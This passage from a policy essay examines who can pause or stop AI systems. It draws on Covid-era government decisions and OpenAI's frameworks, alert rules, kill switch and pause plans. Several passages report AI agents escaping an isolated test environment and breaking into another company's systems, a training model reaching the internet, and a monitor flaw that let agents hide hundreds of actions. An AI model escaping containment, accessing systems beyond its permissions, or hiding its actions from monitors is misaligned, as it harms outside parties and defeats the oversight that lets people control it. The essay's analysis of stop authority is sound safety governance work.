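| UK, for England | The prime minister's circle, with the Cabinet often sidelined | Weak restrictions despite warnings, then a national lockdown from 5 November |
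| Scotland | A small group of ministers | Quick, strict local measures and no nationwide lockdown |
| Wales | The full cabinet, mostly by consensus | Advice to act on 5 October, a two-week lockdown from 23 October |
| Northern Ireland | A politically divided executive | Four weeks of restrictions, when advisers wanted six |

Small groups were in charge in both Scotland and London, but only one of them acted quickly. Wales took 18 days over a decision that its full cabinet could in principle have made in one. The comparison covers only four cases, with different local epidemics, so it cannot show which structure is best, but it does show that concentrating power did not guarantee speed.

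The inquiry concluded that the first lockdown, on 23 March 2020, should have come a week earlier. According to a modelling estimate made with hindsight, this would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by July. The inquiry also thinks earlier, milder restrictions might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary.

Much of what the Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 report criticises happened between scientists giving advice and ministers making decisions. The government's scientific advisers worked fast and well, but ministers never clearly told them the government's objectives. Scientists can estimate how many people a lockdown would save, but whether to recommend one depends on what the government is trying to achieve. The health department also gave Downing Street unjustified assurances that it had the crisis in hand, according to *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable”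 mistakes*, published by Garden Court North, lawyers for bereaved families. A decision-maker who hears only from the department responsible for the problem cannot tell whether its assurances are justified.

Ministers mixed guidance with legal restrictions, so the public too had trouble telling advice from orders, and in some cases the police could not enforce the rules. None of the four governments entered the first lockdown with a plan for leaving it.

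### One decider or a committee

The main argument for a committee is that several people make fewer mistakes than one. A calculation with invented figures shows when this is true. Suppose five people make their errors independently, and each recognises 80 per cent of dangerous AI systems but wrongly judges 10 per cent of safe ones to be dangerous.

| Who can stop the system | Dangerous systems stopped | Safe systems stopped |
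|---|---|---|
| One named person | 80% | 10% |
| A majority of the five | 94% | 1% |
| Any one of the five | 99.97% | 41% |

A majority of the five makes fewer mistakes of both kinds than a single decider, if there is time to gather it. Letting any one of the five order a stop catches nearly every dangerous system, but also stops four in ten safe ones. Most of these stops can be short if resuming follows a different rule. Suppose the system stays off until four of the five agree to resume, and nobody changes their mind. The organisation then ends up running 0.7 per cent of the dangerous systems and keeping 8 per cent of the safe ones stopped. Making it easy to stop and hard to resume therefore lets far fewer dangerous systems run than a simple majority would, but keeps more safe ones off.

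Real committee members see the same data and worry about the same boss, so their errors are not independent and a larger committee helps less. If they all make identical errors, five people do no better than one. A high bar to resume can also prolong a pause indefinitely if one or two members will never agree and the committee has no time limit. Letting one person pause a system while making it hard to resume suits only systems that people can do without for a while. Stopping a hospital's software on one person's word could be more dangerous than letting it run.

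It is sensible to let one person stop the system within minutes and have a group decide within days whether it stays stopped. Neither WHO nor Wisconsin quite did this. At WHO, the person who could act fast usually waited for the slower committee, while in Wisconsin, Palm acted fast but never handed the decision to anyone else.

Power needs to be divided in a similar way between local and central authorities. People close to a problem tend to see it first, which is why the first firefighter to arrive takes command. Central authorities can see several places at once and act when local leaders are reluctant to, as the federal version of Germany's brake did. But a central authority can also make local ones passive. The inquiry found that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments relied too much on London to lead in early 2020. One answer is to let either level stop something, but let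 only the centre order a local team to resume. Inside an AI company, the local team may be the engineers on duty.

### Keeping fast authority in check

A single decision-maker can make mistakes or use an emergency for other purposes. Egypt's government amended its emergency law in May 2020 to let the president close schools and ban gatherings. *The COVID-19 Outbreak in North Africa* found that only 5 of the 18 amendments concerned public health. Others brought military judges into the courts and let the military investigate crimes, and the government could use them in any later emergency. Puerto Rico's governors issued dozens of executive orders during the pandemic. *Emergency powers, anti‐corruption, and policy failures during the COVID‐19 pandemic* says some of those issued in early 2021 were contradictory, confused people and made corruption easier.

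Expiry dates are the usual remedy, but their effect depends on who can renew the power. Puerto Rico's governor at the start of the pandemic extended or changed her state of emergency 22 times in less than ten months. Under Wisconsin's stricter law, an emergency rule lapses after 150 days unless a legislative committee extends it. The UK inquiry also recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports to parliament on how ministers have used them.

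Writing down the reasons for a decision takes little time, even in an emergency. Half a page recording the evidence, the goal and the rejected option would have exposed much of the inconsistency that Mullen and colleagues found, and the next person who has to decide can compare their case with it. A review afterwards also discourages abuse, provided it comes soon enough to be useful. The inquiry published its findings about spring 2020 in November 2025, but ministers needed them by September 2020, when they were about to delay again. An organisation can schedule a short internal review two weeks after every pause, and two weeks after every alarm that did not lead to one.

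Expiry dates conflict with strict conditions for resuming. If a pause lapses after 14 days, the system restarts by default, even if the danger remains. It is better to let the individual's authority lapse and keep the pause in place. After 14 days the decision would pass to the larger group, and the system would stay off until the group voted. The opposite default is easier to defend for orders that confine people to their homes, since nobody should stay confined just because a committee failed to meet.

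## Who can stop a deployment at an AI company?

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to release a model, or appoints someone else to decide, and the board can reverse the decision. The company has published enough about its procedures for outsiders to follow a decision from the first test results to the board. It specifies fairly clearly who raises an alarm, advises, decides and overrides for a launch, but much less clearly who does so for a model that people already use.

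### From test results to the board

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

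Before OpenAI releases a model, staff run automated tests on it and send a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from across the company. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold, or asks for more evidence, such as a laboratory study or an attack by expert testers. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reads a report that lists each way the harm could happen, the safeguard against it and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, request more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose different conditions. OpenAI wants the recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which favours a restriction over a pause.

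The group only advises. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. They may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". This stops advisers from delaying an urgent decision, such as a pause, but it also allows the chief executive to release a model before the advice arrives. OpenAI could instead have prevented delay by giving the group a deadline, such as five working days for an ordinary release and two hours in an emergency.

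The chief executive or designated person also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. A member who advises against a launch may therefore need to be reappointed by the person who wanted it. OpenAI says it keeps the terms short to bring in fresh perspectives while allowing some members to stay. Having the board appoint members would serve that purpose equally well and make their advice more independent.

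The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can review decisions and demand reports from the chief executive, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. How effective these powers are depends on when the committee learns of a release. OpenAI does not require the committee's approval before a release or set a deadline for telling the committee about one. If the board learns of a bad release a week late, it can still withdraw the model, but it cannot take back what users have already obtained from it.

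Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework or ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. OpenAI promises to investigate such reports but sets no deadline. If a danger develops quickly, staff can ask the group to use a fast track, and its chair is supposed to arrange an immediate response with the chief executive. OpenAI does not specify how many hours this should take. The chief executive may name a deputy but is not required to do so before an emergency.

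### When people are already using the model

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 and said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). The new document's section on responsibility assigns it to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for complying with the European code of practice. OpenAI refers readers who want details of how it governs deployment to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework that gives the chief executive the final decision.

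The board of OpenAI's Irish company also oversees severe risks for European purposes. OpenAI does not say whether that board could withdraw a model from Europe if the chief executive objected. They could easily disagree, because European regulators would pursue the Irish company, while people in California would worry about most of the lost revenue and the damage to OpenAI's competitive position.

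The gap matters most after an incident. OpenAI has teams that investigate incidents and, if necessary, "take action to mitigate and contain" them. This could range from blocking one account to withdrawing a model from all users. OpenAI's public description does not specify which of these steps the teams may take alone and which need the chief executive's approval. Its internal response plan may specify this, but customers and regulators cannot know whom to press for a decision.

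The table compares the three situations that OpenAI's documents cover.

| Situation | Who raises the alarm | Who advises | Who decides | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of a new model (rules of April 2025) | Testing staff, or any employee | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a designated person | Board |
| Incident with a released model (rules of May 2026) | Monitoring software, staff, users, regulators or the press | Not stated | Response teams, but the limits of their power are not stated | Not stated for incidents |
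| Serious alert during training or testing (rule of August 2026) | Monitoring software | Not stated | Safety, security and research teams | Not stated |

The board's general power to reverse decisions presumably covers the last two rows as well. But a board committee is unlikely to meet in time to affect the first hours of an incident, so OpenAI still needs to decide who can overrule the teams during those hours.

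Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews every launch that the framework covers. In November 2026, OpenAI described the group's role more vaguely, writing that the conclusions of the company's safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board's committee. The wording may be looser because there are now more reviews than the group could attend. Even so, a company that makes an adviser's involvement optional should say who decides when to involve them.

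### Who decides that work on a Critical model may continue?

The Preparedness Framework contains one unusually firm trigger. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025, OpenAI had not specified any such safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before a model reached the threshold.

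According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company began to treat Astra as possibly Critical on 7 August 2026, and had placed no earlier model at that level. OpenAI was still rewriting its Preparedness Framework that month, and much of it dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Someone therefore had to improvise a response while the company was still revising the rules for it.

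OpenAI responded with a partial halt. In mid-August, it said that some training and testing of Astra met its new, stricter security requirements and that many other jobs would remain paused until they did too. Safety research moved to the secure systems ahead of other work. This was a sensible division, and OpenAI reported that the stricter standards had caused great cost and delay. But a rule to "halt until we have specified adequate safeguards" gives a lot of power to whoever decides that the specification is adequate. The August statement uses "we" throughout and names nobody. Under the 2025 framework, the decision belonged to the chief executive, who also has the strongest reasons to want the work to continue.

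### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's rule for alerts during training and testing, which it described on 18 August, gives staff half an hour to show that an alert is false. If they haven't done so by then, OpenAI expects them to stop the work.

OpenAI's monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity each time it produces a *token*, a word or part of a word. When the detectors find something suspicious, they pass it to automated investigators that use more computing power and read the model's reasoning, its actions and the whole sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, stolen data, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If the system finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and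 research teams. If those teams "cannot conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This two-sentence plan is nearly complete, with a trigger, a group that decides, a time limit, an action and a default. The default is the best part because it settles in advance what to do when people are unsure. If an engineer has looked at the records for half an hour and still doesn't know what happened, they don't have to persuade anyone that the danger is real.

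OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model can use tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It extended the requirement to all use of Astra with tools after 7 August. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing it monitors, and this extra computing is needed even if no alert leads to a pause.

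If an alert takes the full 30 minutes to arrive and staff investigate for another 30, the model keeps running for an hour. Whether that is fast enough depends on what the model is doing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and later broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When OpenAI replayed the records through its new monitoring, an alert went out about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had then investigated for the full 30 minutes and paused the agents, they would have done so more than a day before the break-in.

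The replay is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitoring partly in response to that incident. A trigger that would have caught the last emergency may miss a different one, as with the World Bank's insurance for Ebola. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, which both assess AI safety, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. The 30-minute rule does nothing about actions that the monitors miss. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards in use, though the two organisations had not checked the fixes.

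OpenAI may not have followed the rule in September, when a model in training got onto the internet. The alert came within 15 minutes. If OpenAI gave it the highest priority, the teams should have paused the run within about 45 minutes of the breach, but they let it continue for about two and a half hours.

### What the rule leaves unsaid

The alert goes to three teams, and the rule names no individual in any of them, so each team could assume that another is handling the pause. The teams could also disagree: the research team, which knows its own experiment, may be sure that the alert is false while the security team isn't. OpenAI's wording suggests that the activity should then stop, because the teams together have not reached a conclusion, but an engineer handling an alert at night shouldn't have to work that out. The rule would be clearer if it let any one team pause the activity and required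 all three to agree that an alert is false before dismissing it.

OpenAI also does not say what happens if nobody answers. The teams are "expected" to pause the activity, so the default still requires a person to act. The automatic pause in OpenAI's late September guidelines is stronger because the run stays paused even if the person on duty fails to respond.

It is unclear whether "the activity" to be paused means one conversation, one training run or every run that uses the same model. If an agent has found a weakness in a system that many experiments share, pausing only the run that triggered the alert leaves the others exposed. OpenAI also does not say whether a senior researcher can overrule the pause, who may end it or what evidence they would need. Without a condition for ending the pause, a team could pause a run at minute 29, talk for ten minutes and restart it without learning anything.

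Two or three more sentences would fix most of these omissions. OpenAI may already have such sentences in its internal instructions, and publishing them would reveal little that an attacker could use.

### The switch and the person who uses it

Control Room, the central switch that OpenAI introduced in November, solves a technical part of the problem. Each research job gets an identification number, which it must send with every request for model output. The system that runs the model then checks whether the job still has permission. After someone cancels the permission, the rest of the job's program may keep running, but it gets no more output from the model. A cancellation can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the system briefly stores permissions to cope with the number of requests. Raj reported that the company hopes to reduce this delay to zero.

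OpenAI put the switch there because researchers constantly rewrite their own programs, and a safety mechanism inside each program would be easy to break. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case. So whoever approves safety cases can prevent a job from starting, in addition to the people who can stop it later.

A researcher or a monitoring system can order a stop, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. This distributes the power widely and sensibly, but OpenAI has not published how often the switch has been used or how many stops were false alarms, and no independent test results are available. The 35 seconds are also only the last part of the delay. In the September incident, hours passed between the alert and the stop.

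Rosenbacke and colleagues describe this difference as one between technical and institutional control. *Technical control* is whether anyone can monitor, limit or stop an AI system. *Institutional control* is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Control Room gives OpenAI more technical control over its research, but it doesn't change who appoints the Safety Advisory Group or whether an engineer would feel safe stopping the company's most expensive training run.

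People with the authority and the technical means to stop a deployment may still lack the information they need to decide to do it. Engineers at OpenAI noticed some of the agents' unauthorised internet traffic in May 2026, two months before an audit revealed how serious it was. Many people could presumably have stopped the work in May, but nobody understood that they needed to.

Companies have published more about how a model should behave when it is stopped than about who stops it. Anthropic's rules for its models forbid them to resist being shut down. Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct in September 2026 that does the same, and also forbids models to expand their own tasks without permission or hide their reasoning from auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that such rules do not settle who can shut a model down, who decides to do it, and who is accountable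 for a failure to do it.

### A test for companies' answers

*Who Can Say No?* was written to get companies to answer such questions in public. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside the company can stop a system and who answers for letting it continue, who outside the company checks that decision and what they can do if they disagree, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it. They expect companies to reply with fluent statements that nobody can verify, so they require every answer to include four things:

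- A named person who owns the decision. A committee or a job title is not enough.
- The date on which the arrangement took effect or will take effect.
- A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that the company has used, or has tested while independent observers watched. If it has done neither, it should say so.

OpenAI's published rules for releasing a model would fail this test, although they are dated. They give the decision to the chief executive "or a person designated by them", so an outsider cannot tell who made a given decision. They include no count of recommendations the chief executive rejected or launches that changed after the Safety Advisory Group objected. OpenAI has used its power to stop work, most visibly when it paused some training for two weeks in August 2026, but it did not say who gave the order.

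The requirement for a tested stop is probably the most useful of the four, because an organisation can satisfy it without an emergency. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI gave safety drills a lower priority and put more effort into continuously attacking and assessing its safeguards. This tests whether the safeguards work, but it doesn't check what a drill would, such as whether the designated deputy knows they are the deputy.

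Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a written record of each important decision before anyone acts on it, with the evidence, the objections, the person who decided and whether the decision could still be undone. The public summary would name anyone who overrode a warning, but the names of the people who raised it would stay confidential. A later review would judge whether the decision was reasonable given what people knew at the time, even if it turned out badly. If decisions were judged only by their outcomes, a decision-maker might stop everything to avoid blame, or might avoid asking questions so that no warning appears in the record.

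Always requiring an individual's name is harder to justify. People go on holiday and change jobs, and an employee whose name is public could face harassment after an unpopular pause. A company could publish the job title and keep a dated internal list of who held it, which a regulator could inspect. That would preserve most of the accountability, though Rosenbacke and colleagues would count it as a failure.

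### The case for an outside supervisor

Everyone with power over an OpenAI launch works for OpenAI or sits on one of its boards. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues found no leading AI company that had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the outside assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI that November can study its models and publish findings. Rosenbacke and colleagues think access and publication are not enough.

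They propose a supervisor with a team inside each company. All the participating companies would pay into a common fund, and an independent body would employ the team, so no company could punish its own supervisor by cutting the budget. The supervisor would take a concern to a named senior person in the company, then to the board, then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The person with the power to stop work would not report to the chief executive. That power would cover a short published list of actions:

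- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of ability
- letting AI agents operate outside an isolated environment.

The supervisor could also order a short emergency stop. Only the independent body could extend it, and the company would have the right to a fast appeal. The supervisor would also have to record decisions not to act, because never using a power may be as dangerous as using it badly.

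The list does not include withdrawing a model already in public use. If a released chatbot began giving out instructions for making a weapon, the supervisor could object to the next release but would have no clear power over the current one, unless the model was also working as an agent. The omission is surprising in a paper about who can say no, and it would be simple to fix.

Companies would agree to all this by contract at first, and the law would require it later. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a company could leave the scheme or move the work to another country if a stop would cost it billions. They suggest that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers refuse to deal with any company that leaves, and that the power to stop work take effect only once an agreed number of companies have signed. For now, they ask only that companies publish who holds each power, because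 a company can do that alone without slowing down.

### An argument by analogy

No AI company has tried such a supervisor, so the case for one depends on precedents from other fields. Rosenbacke and colleagues collected fifty, from football referees and Roman tribunes to aircraft inspectors. Bank supervision is the closest precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its own members when rumours spread about them and suspended or expelled those that failed. Law later replaced the agreement between the banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues take this as evidence that a contract can be a workable way to start.

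The comparison is weaker on the most important point, the penalty for being outside the system. A bank expelled from the clearing house lost a service it needed every day to settle payments. An AI company that left a supervision agreement would lose nothing comparable unless investors and cloud providers turned it away, which would mean giving up a very profitable customer. Bank supervisors can also base their decisions on long-established measures, such as how much capital a bank holds against its losses, whereas an AI supervisor would have to rely on the same inconclusive tests and judgement calls that make OpenAI's own thresholds hard to apply.

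Those with the power to intervene may also fail to use it. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had been worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers before the bank collapsed in 2023. Rosenbacke and colleagues include this case and describe their precedents as "principles, not proof". They also acknowledge that frontier AI is faster than anything on their list, crosses borders, can do irreversible harm and may be able to plan around whoever is checking it.

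The fifty cases were chosen as illustrations, so they cannot show how often outside supervision works. A fair test would also include industries that did well without an outsider who could stop them, and supervisors who stopped things for no good reason. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, which companies might buy if the proposal succeeded.

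The precedents support making reviewers independent more strongly than they support giving reviewers the power to stop a deployment. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen took millions from Enron while approving its accounts. American regulators let Boeing check parts of its own 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. These failures happened because the people doing the checking depended on, or were part of, the company they were checking, regardless of how fast the technology changed. The same problem exists when a chief executive appoints the advisers who review his or her launches. A company could reduce this problem without any contract by letting its board appoint the advisers.

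The power to stop work needs to be tested, and a small test would be fairly easy now that OpenAI can halt a single research job in under a minute. The company could let its outside assessors stop one job of their choice, without warning, within the next six months. Observers would record how long the stop took, whether anyone tried to overrule it, and who thought they were allowed to restart the job.

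## What should a pause be for, and when should it end?

Anyone who restarts an AI system needs to know what the pause was supposed to achieve. A pause can have at least five goals, and each requires stopping different things for a different length of time.

| Goal | What to stop | Likely length | When the pause can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contain harm that is under way | Anything that may be causing it | Hours or days | A narrower measure blocks the harm |
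| Find out what happened | Anything that could repeat the harm or destroy evidence | Days or weeks | Investigators have answered a question that the company wrote down at the start |
| Repair a fault | The faulty part | Until the repair works | Testers cannot reproduce the fault and have found no new one |
| Put safeguards in place | Every use that needs the safeguard | Weeks or months | Testers have tried to defeat the safeguard and failed |
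| Give others time to prepare | Release to people who could misuse the system | A fixed period | Named organisations have taken named steps, or the period is over |

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish containment from repair using the example of a user who designs a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Closing the account contains the harm if the user hasn't shared the design. If the user has already circulated it, containment has failed, but the company still has to change the model so that nobody else can do the same. It then has to test that the change works and hasn't caused a new fault. A company that only wanted to contain the harm might end the pause as soon as it had closed the account.

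Containing harm can also make it harder to find out what happened, so security teams sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn who it is. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, a user asks a model with internet access to develop an antiviral drug, and the model starts hijacking requests to other copies of itself to get more computing power. About 15 per cent of requests get unrelated answers. Once users have marked 3 per cent of answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers. The security team studies the strange answers those customers are still getting, notices that they all concern biology, and concludes by 5 a.m. that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader shuts the model down on their own authority.

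A full shutdown at the start would have removed the answers that helped the team. But without one, essential customers got unreliable answers for longer, which would be hard to defend if one of them was a hospital. The 3 per cent limit was also slow to trigger, because only about a tenth of the strange answers reached a person who could mark them. Even if users marked every one they saw, the fault had to affect 30 per cent of requests before these complaints alone reached the limit.

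If a pause is meant to give others time to prepare, the plan needs to list who they are. For example, a company might hold back a model that is good at finding software flaws until 20 named software makers have fixed the worst ones or 90 days have passed. Without the 90-day limit, one slow firm could delay the release indefinitely.

### When nobody states the goal

Suppose a company switches off a chatbot for two weeks after it encourages a user to harm himself, and says only that it is taking time to get things right. The chatbot harms no other users in those two weeks, but only because it is off. Staff may consider the pause a success if they thought it was meant to calm the press, but a failure if they thought it was meant to find the cause.

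The pause may also outlast its purpose. The engineers fix the original fault in four days, but then somebody suggests improving the filters while the chatbot is off, and the lawyers ask for new terms of use. Six weeks later the chatbot is still off for reasons that would never have justified switching it off. Or the pause may end too early because reporters have lost interest, customers are complaining and nobody can point to a condition the company has yet to meet.

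American drug regulators have a good way of preventing this. A *clinical hold* is an FDA order to delay or suspend a drug trial. Under the FDA's *IND Clinical Holds* (2018), the agency can impose a hold by telephone, but within 30 days it must send the drug company a letter giving the specific reasons and the steps needed to resolve them. An AI company could also stop first and explain later, though the explanation should take hours rather than weeks.

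### When the goal is only to learn

In the first hours after an incident, a company may know too little to state a precise goal. If it guesses that the fault is in the filters and announces a pause to repair them, staff may keep working on the filters after the evidence points elsewhere. It is reasonable to make learning the first goal, but "to understand the incident" is too vague, because people can always understand an incident better. The company could write this instead:

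*By noon on Friday, the head of safety will report whether the wrong answers began with Monday's update. If they did, we will return to the previous version. If they did not, or we cannot tell, the review group will decide on Friday what to investigate next and whether to stop more or less of the service.*

CDC's RotaShield pause was likewise meant to answer a question by a set date. Setting a review date means someone has to decide what to do even if the question is still unanswered. The company can then extend the pause to answer a new question, or change the goal, as long as it records the reason. If it has already extended the pause twice to answer the same question, more time probably won't help, and it should choose between a permanent restriction, retiring the system and accepting the risk.

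### Measures short of a full stop

*Deployment Corrections* sorts the available measures into five groups, which companies can combine:

- **Limits on users.** The company blocks known abusers, or admits only an approved list. If it has prepared the list beforehand, it can cut off everyone else in an emergency without cutting off hospitals.
- **Limits on frequency.** It caps the number of prompts per hour, users or applications.
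- **Limits on capabilities.** It filters outputs, shortens the text a model can take into account at once, or stops the model setting itself new tasks.
- **Limits on uses.** It forbids high-stakes applications, removes tools such as web browsing, or offers a version that does only one job.
- **Shutdown.** It takes the model off the market, cuts the power, or destroys the model. It can also forbid any return until independent reviewers approve.

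A cap on the number of prompts is useful against disinformation, where the harm depends on volume, but does little if a single answer can help someone make a weapon. Forbidding high-stakes uses works only if the company knows what its customers are doing. O'Brien and colleagues point out that training a model to refuse dangerous requests steers it away from the answers without removing its ability to give them. A company that relies on such training should therefore keep testing for ways to get around it after the model is back in use.

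A narrow restriction is best when the company knows the cause of the problem. If it doesn't, it may have to stop more at first and narrow the restriction as it learns more. The FDA can similarly limit a restriction on drug research with a *partial hold*, which stops some trials of a drug, or part of one trial, while the rest continue.

### People who depend on the system

Stopping a system can hurt people who rely on it. During a clinical hold, no new patients may start the treatment, and those already taking it must usually stop. But NIH's *Responding to a Clinical Hold* (2024) says the FDA may let some continue if the likely benefits outweigh the risks. A company with a faulty counselling chatbot could likewise close it to new users but let existing users continue under a human counsellor's supervision, if suddenly losing the chatbot would be more dangerous for them than continuing to use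 it this way.

O'Brien and colleagues advise companies to agree in advance with their safety-critical customers on a *fallback*, a substitute to use during a pause. The fallback could be continued access through an approved list, an earlier version of the model, ordinary software or a human. They want contracts to require such plans and allow the company to restrict the model. A contract that promises a minimum uptime should make an exception for emergencies, since the company might otherwise restart a dangerous model to avoid breaching the contract.

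A fallback also needs enough capacity. A hospital that has replaced most of its telephone staff with an AI system cannot get them back within hours. Returning to an earlier version can also go wrong, particularly if the newer one has changed stored data. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends a tested recovery procedure for the return, which may include restoring a saved copy of the system's memory. Some actions have effects on the outside world that cannot be reversed, so the paper recommends identifying those actions before switching on the new version and controlling them more strictly. For some uses, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as a case where it may be safer to limit the AI's role from the start.

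### Evidence or elapsed time

In August 2026, OpenAI described a two-week pause in training models intended for release, and a separate hold on its largest planned run until it had more evidence that the model would behave as intended. This gave the hold a condition for ending, though a loose one. OpenAI tightened security during the two-week pause, but it is unclear from its account whether the pause ended because that work was finished or because two weeks had passed.

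A time limit is a good way to end a pause if the danger fades by itself, or if the goal is to give others a fixed period to prepare. Otherwise the company needs evidence that the system is safe to restart, and a lack of incidents while it is switched off provides none. Testing provides some, but less than people may expect. If testers ask a model *n* randomly chosen questions and it makes no dangerous errors, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 3/*n*. After 300 answers without a dangerous error, the rate could still be 1 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 such answers.

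The tests for ending a pause also have to match what the model can do. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considers a model that has caused losses while its abilities exceeded its safeguards. The paper proposes that the operator stop the model, audit everything it did in that period, repair the damage, and restart it only after validating the safeguards against the ability it has shown. This is stricter than checking that the original attack no longer works, because a capable model or user may find another way around the safeguards.

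### Who certifies, and what happens if nobody does

The people who made a repair shouldn't be the only ones to decide that it works. In a clinical hold, the drug company fixes the problems and the FDA decides whether the trial may resume. A division director makes that decision and cannot delegate it to anyone more junior. Reviewers record their recommendations in writing, and a team leader who disagrees files a separate review. OpenAI, by contrast, ended its September 2026 pause after 11 days based on its own tests and repairs, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest involving outside auditors and testers before a model returns. Outside review takes time, so a separate team inside the company may be enough for a small restriction.

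A system can also return in stages. The FDA may replace a full hold with a partial one, and *Beyond Training* includes a "shadow" stage for updates, where the new version typically runs alongside the old one without affecting users. IT Brief New Zealand quoted OpenAI as saying that limited access to an internal model had let the company observe problems, pause, and restore access after testing the changes. A staged return provides evidence from real use while fewer people are at risk, provided somebody has decided what would stop the next stage.

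The plan must also cover what happens if a review date passes without a decision. A new clinical trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the FDA objects, but a trial the FDA has put on hold stays stopped until the FDA allows it to resume. The different defaults make sense because a trial on hold has a known problem. WHO's temporary recommendations to countries during an international emergency expire after three months unless WHO renews them, as ASIL's *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains.

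Keeping an AI system off is the safer default after it has caused serious harm, but the pause can become a permanent withdrawal without anyone deciding that it should. A drug application may become inactive if a hold on it remains unresolved for more than a year. An AI company can similarly set a final date for deciding whether to retire a paused system.

### A plan for a medical-advice service

Suppose a company runs an AI service that gives medical advice to 40,000 patients a day, about 4,000 of whom ask how much of a medicine to take. Pharmacists check a random 500 of the answers to these questions every day, and normally about one is unsafe, meaning it recommends a dose outside the safe range for that patient. The company writes this plan before launch.

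| Part of the plan | What it says |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Five or more unsafe answers in the day's 500, or one confirmed injury from an unsafe answer |
| Decider | The clinical safety officer on duty |
| Deputy | The senior pharmacist on duty, with the same power, if the officer has not answered within 10 minutes |
| Immediate action | Switch off answers about doses and leave the rest of the service on |
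| Default action | Software switches off dose answers if nobody has decided within 30 minutes |
| Fallback | The medicine's leaflet for standard adult doses, and a nurse on the telephone for everything else |
| Goal | Protect patients from unsafe answers, find the cause within 72 hours, and repair it |
| Exit condition | A written explanation of the cause, and no more than 10 unsafe answers to 3,000 new test questions |
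| Exit after a false alarm | No common cause, and no more than 6 unsafe answers among another 1,500 from the same day |
| Certification | Two of three people: the medical director and two doctors from outside the company |
| Review date | 72 hours after the pause begins |
| Default on the review date | Dose answers stay off, and the company withdraws them permanently after 30 days unless the board decides otherwise |
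| People to inform | Nurses immediately, patients who may have had unsafe answers within two hours, and the regulator within 24 hours |

*AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a 24-hour limit for reporting national security incidents to a government agency.

If the service is working normally, chance alone will set off the sampling trigger about once every nine months. If the share of unsafe answers rises from 0.2 to 2 per cent, the trigger has about a 97 per cent chance of firing on the first day. But the trigger would probably miss a deadly error that affects one answer in 10,000, because a day's sample has only a 5 per cent chance of including such an answer. So a single confirmed injury also triggers the plan.

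Requiring 3,000 safe answers out of 3,000 before the service returns would be a mistake, because even a normal service gives about six unsafe ones and would pass only about once in 400 attempts. If the test allows up to 10 unsafe answers, a service that is back to normal passes about 96 per cent of the time, provided the test questions are as hard as patients' questions. A service that still answers unsafely 1 per cent of the time would almost certainly fail.

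About 1,200 of the 4,000 daily questions involve children, pregnancy or other complications that the leaflet cannot settle. The nurses can take 1,500 extra calls a day, so the fallback has enough capacity, though patients will wait longer.

### A real alarm

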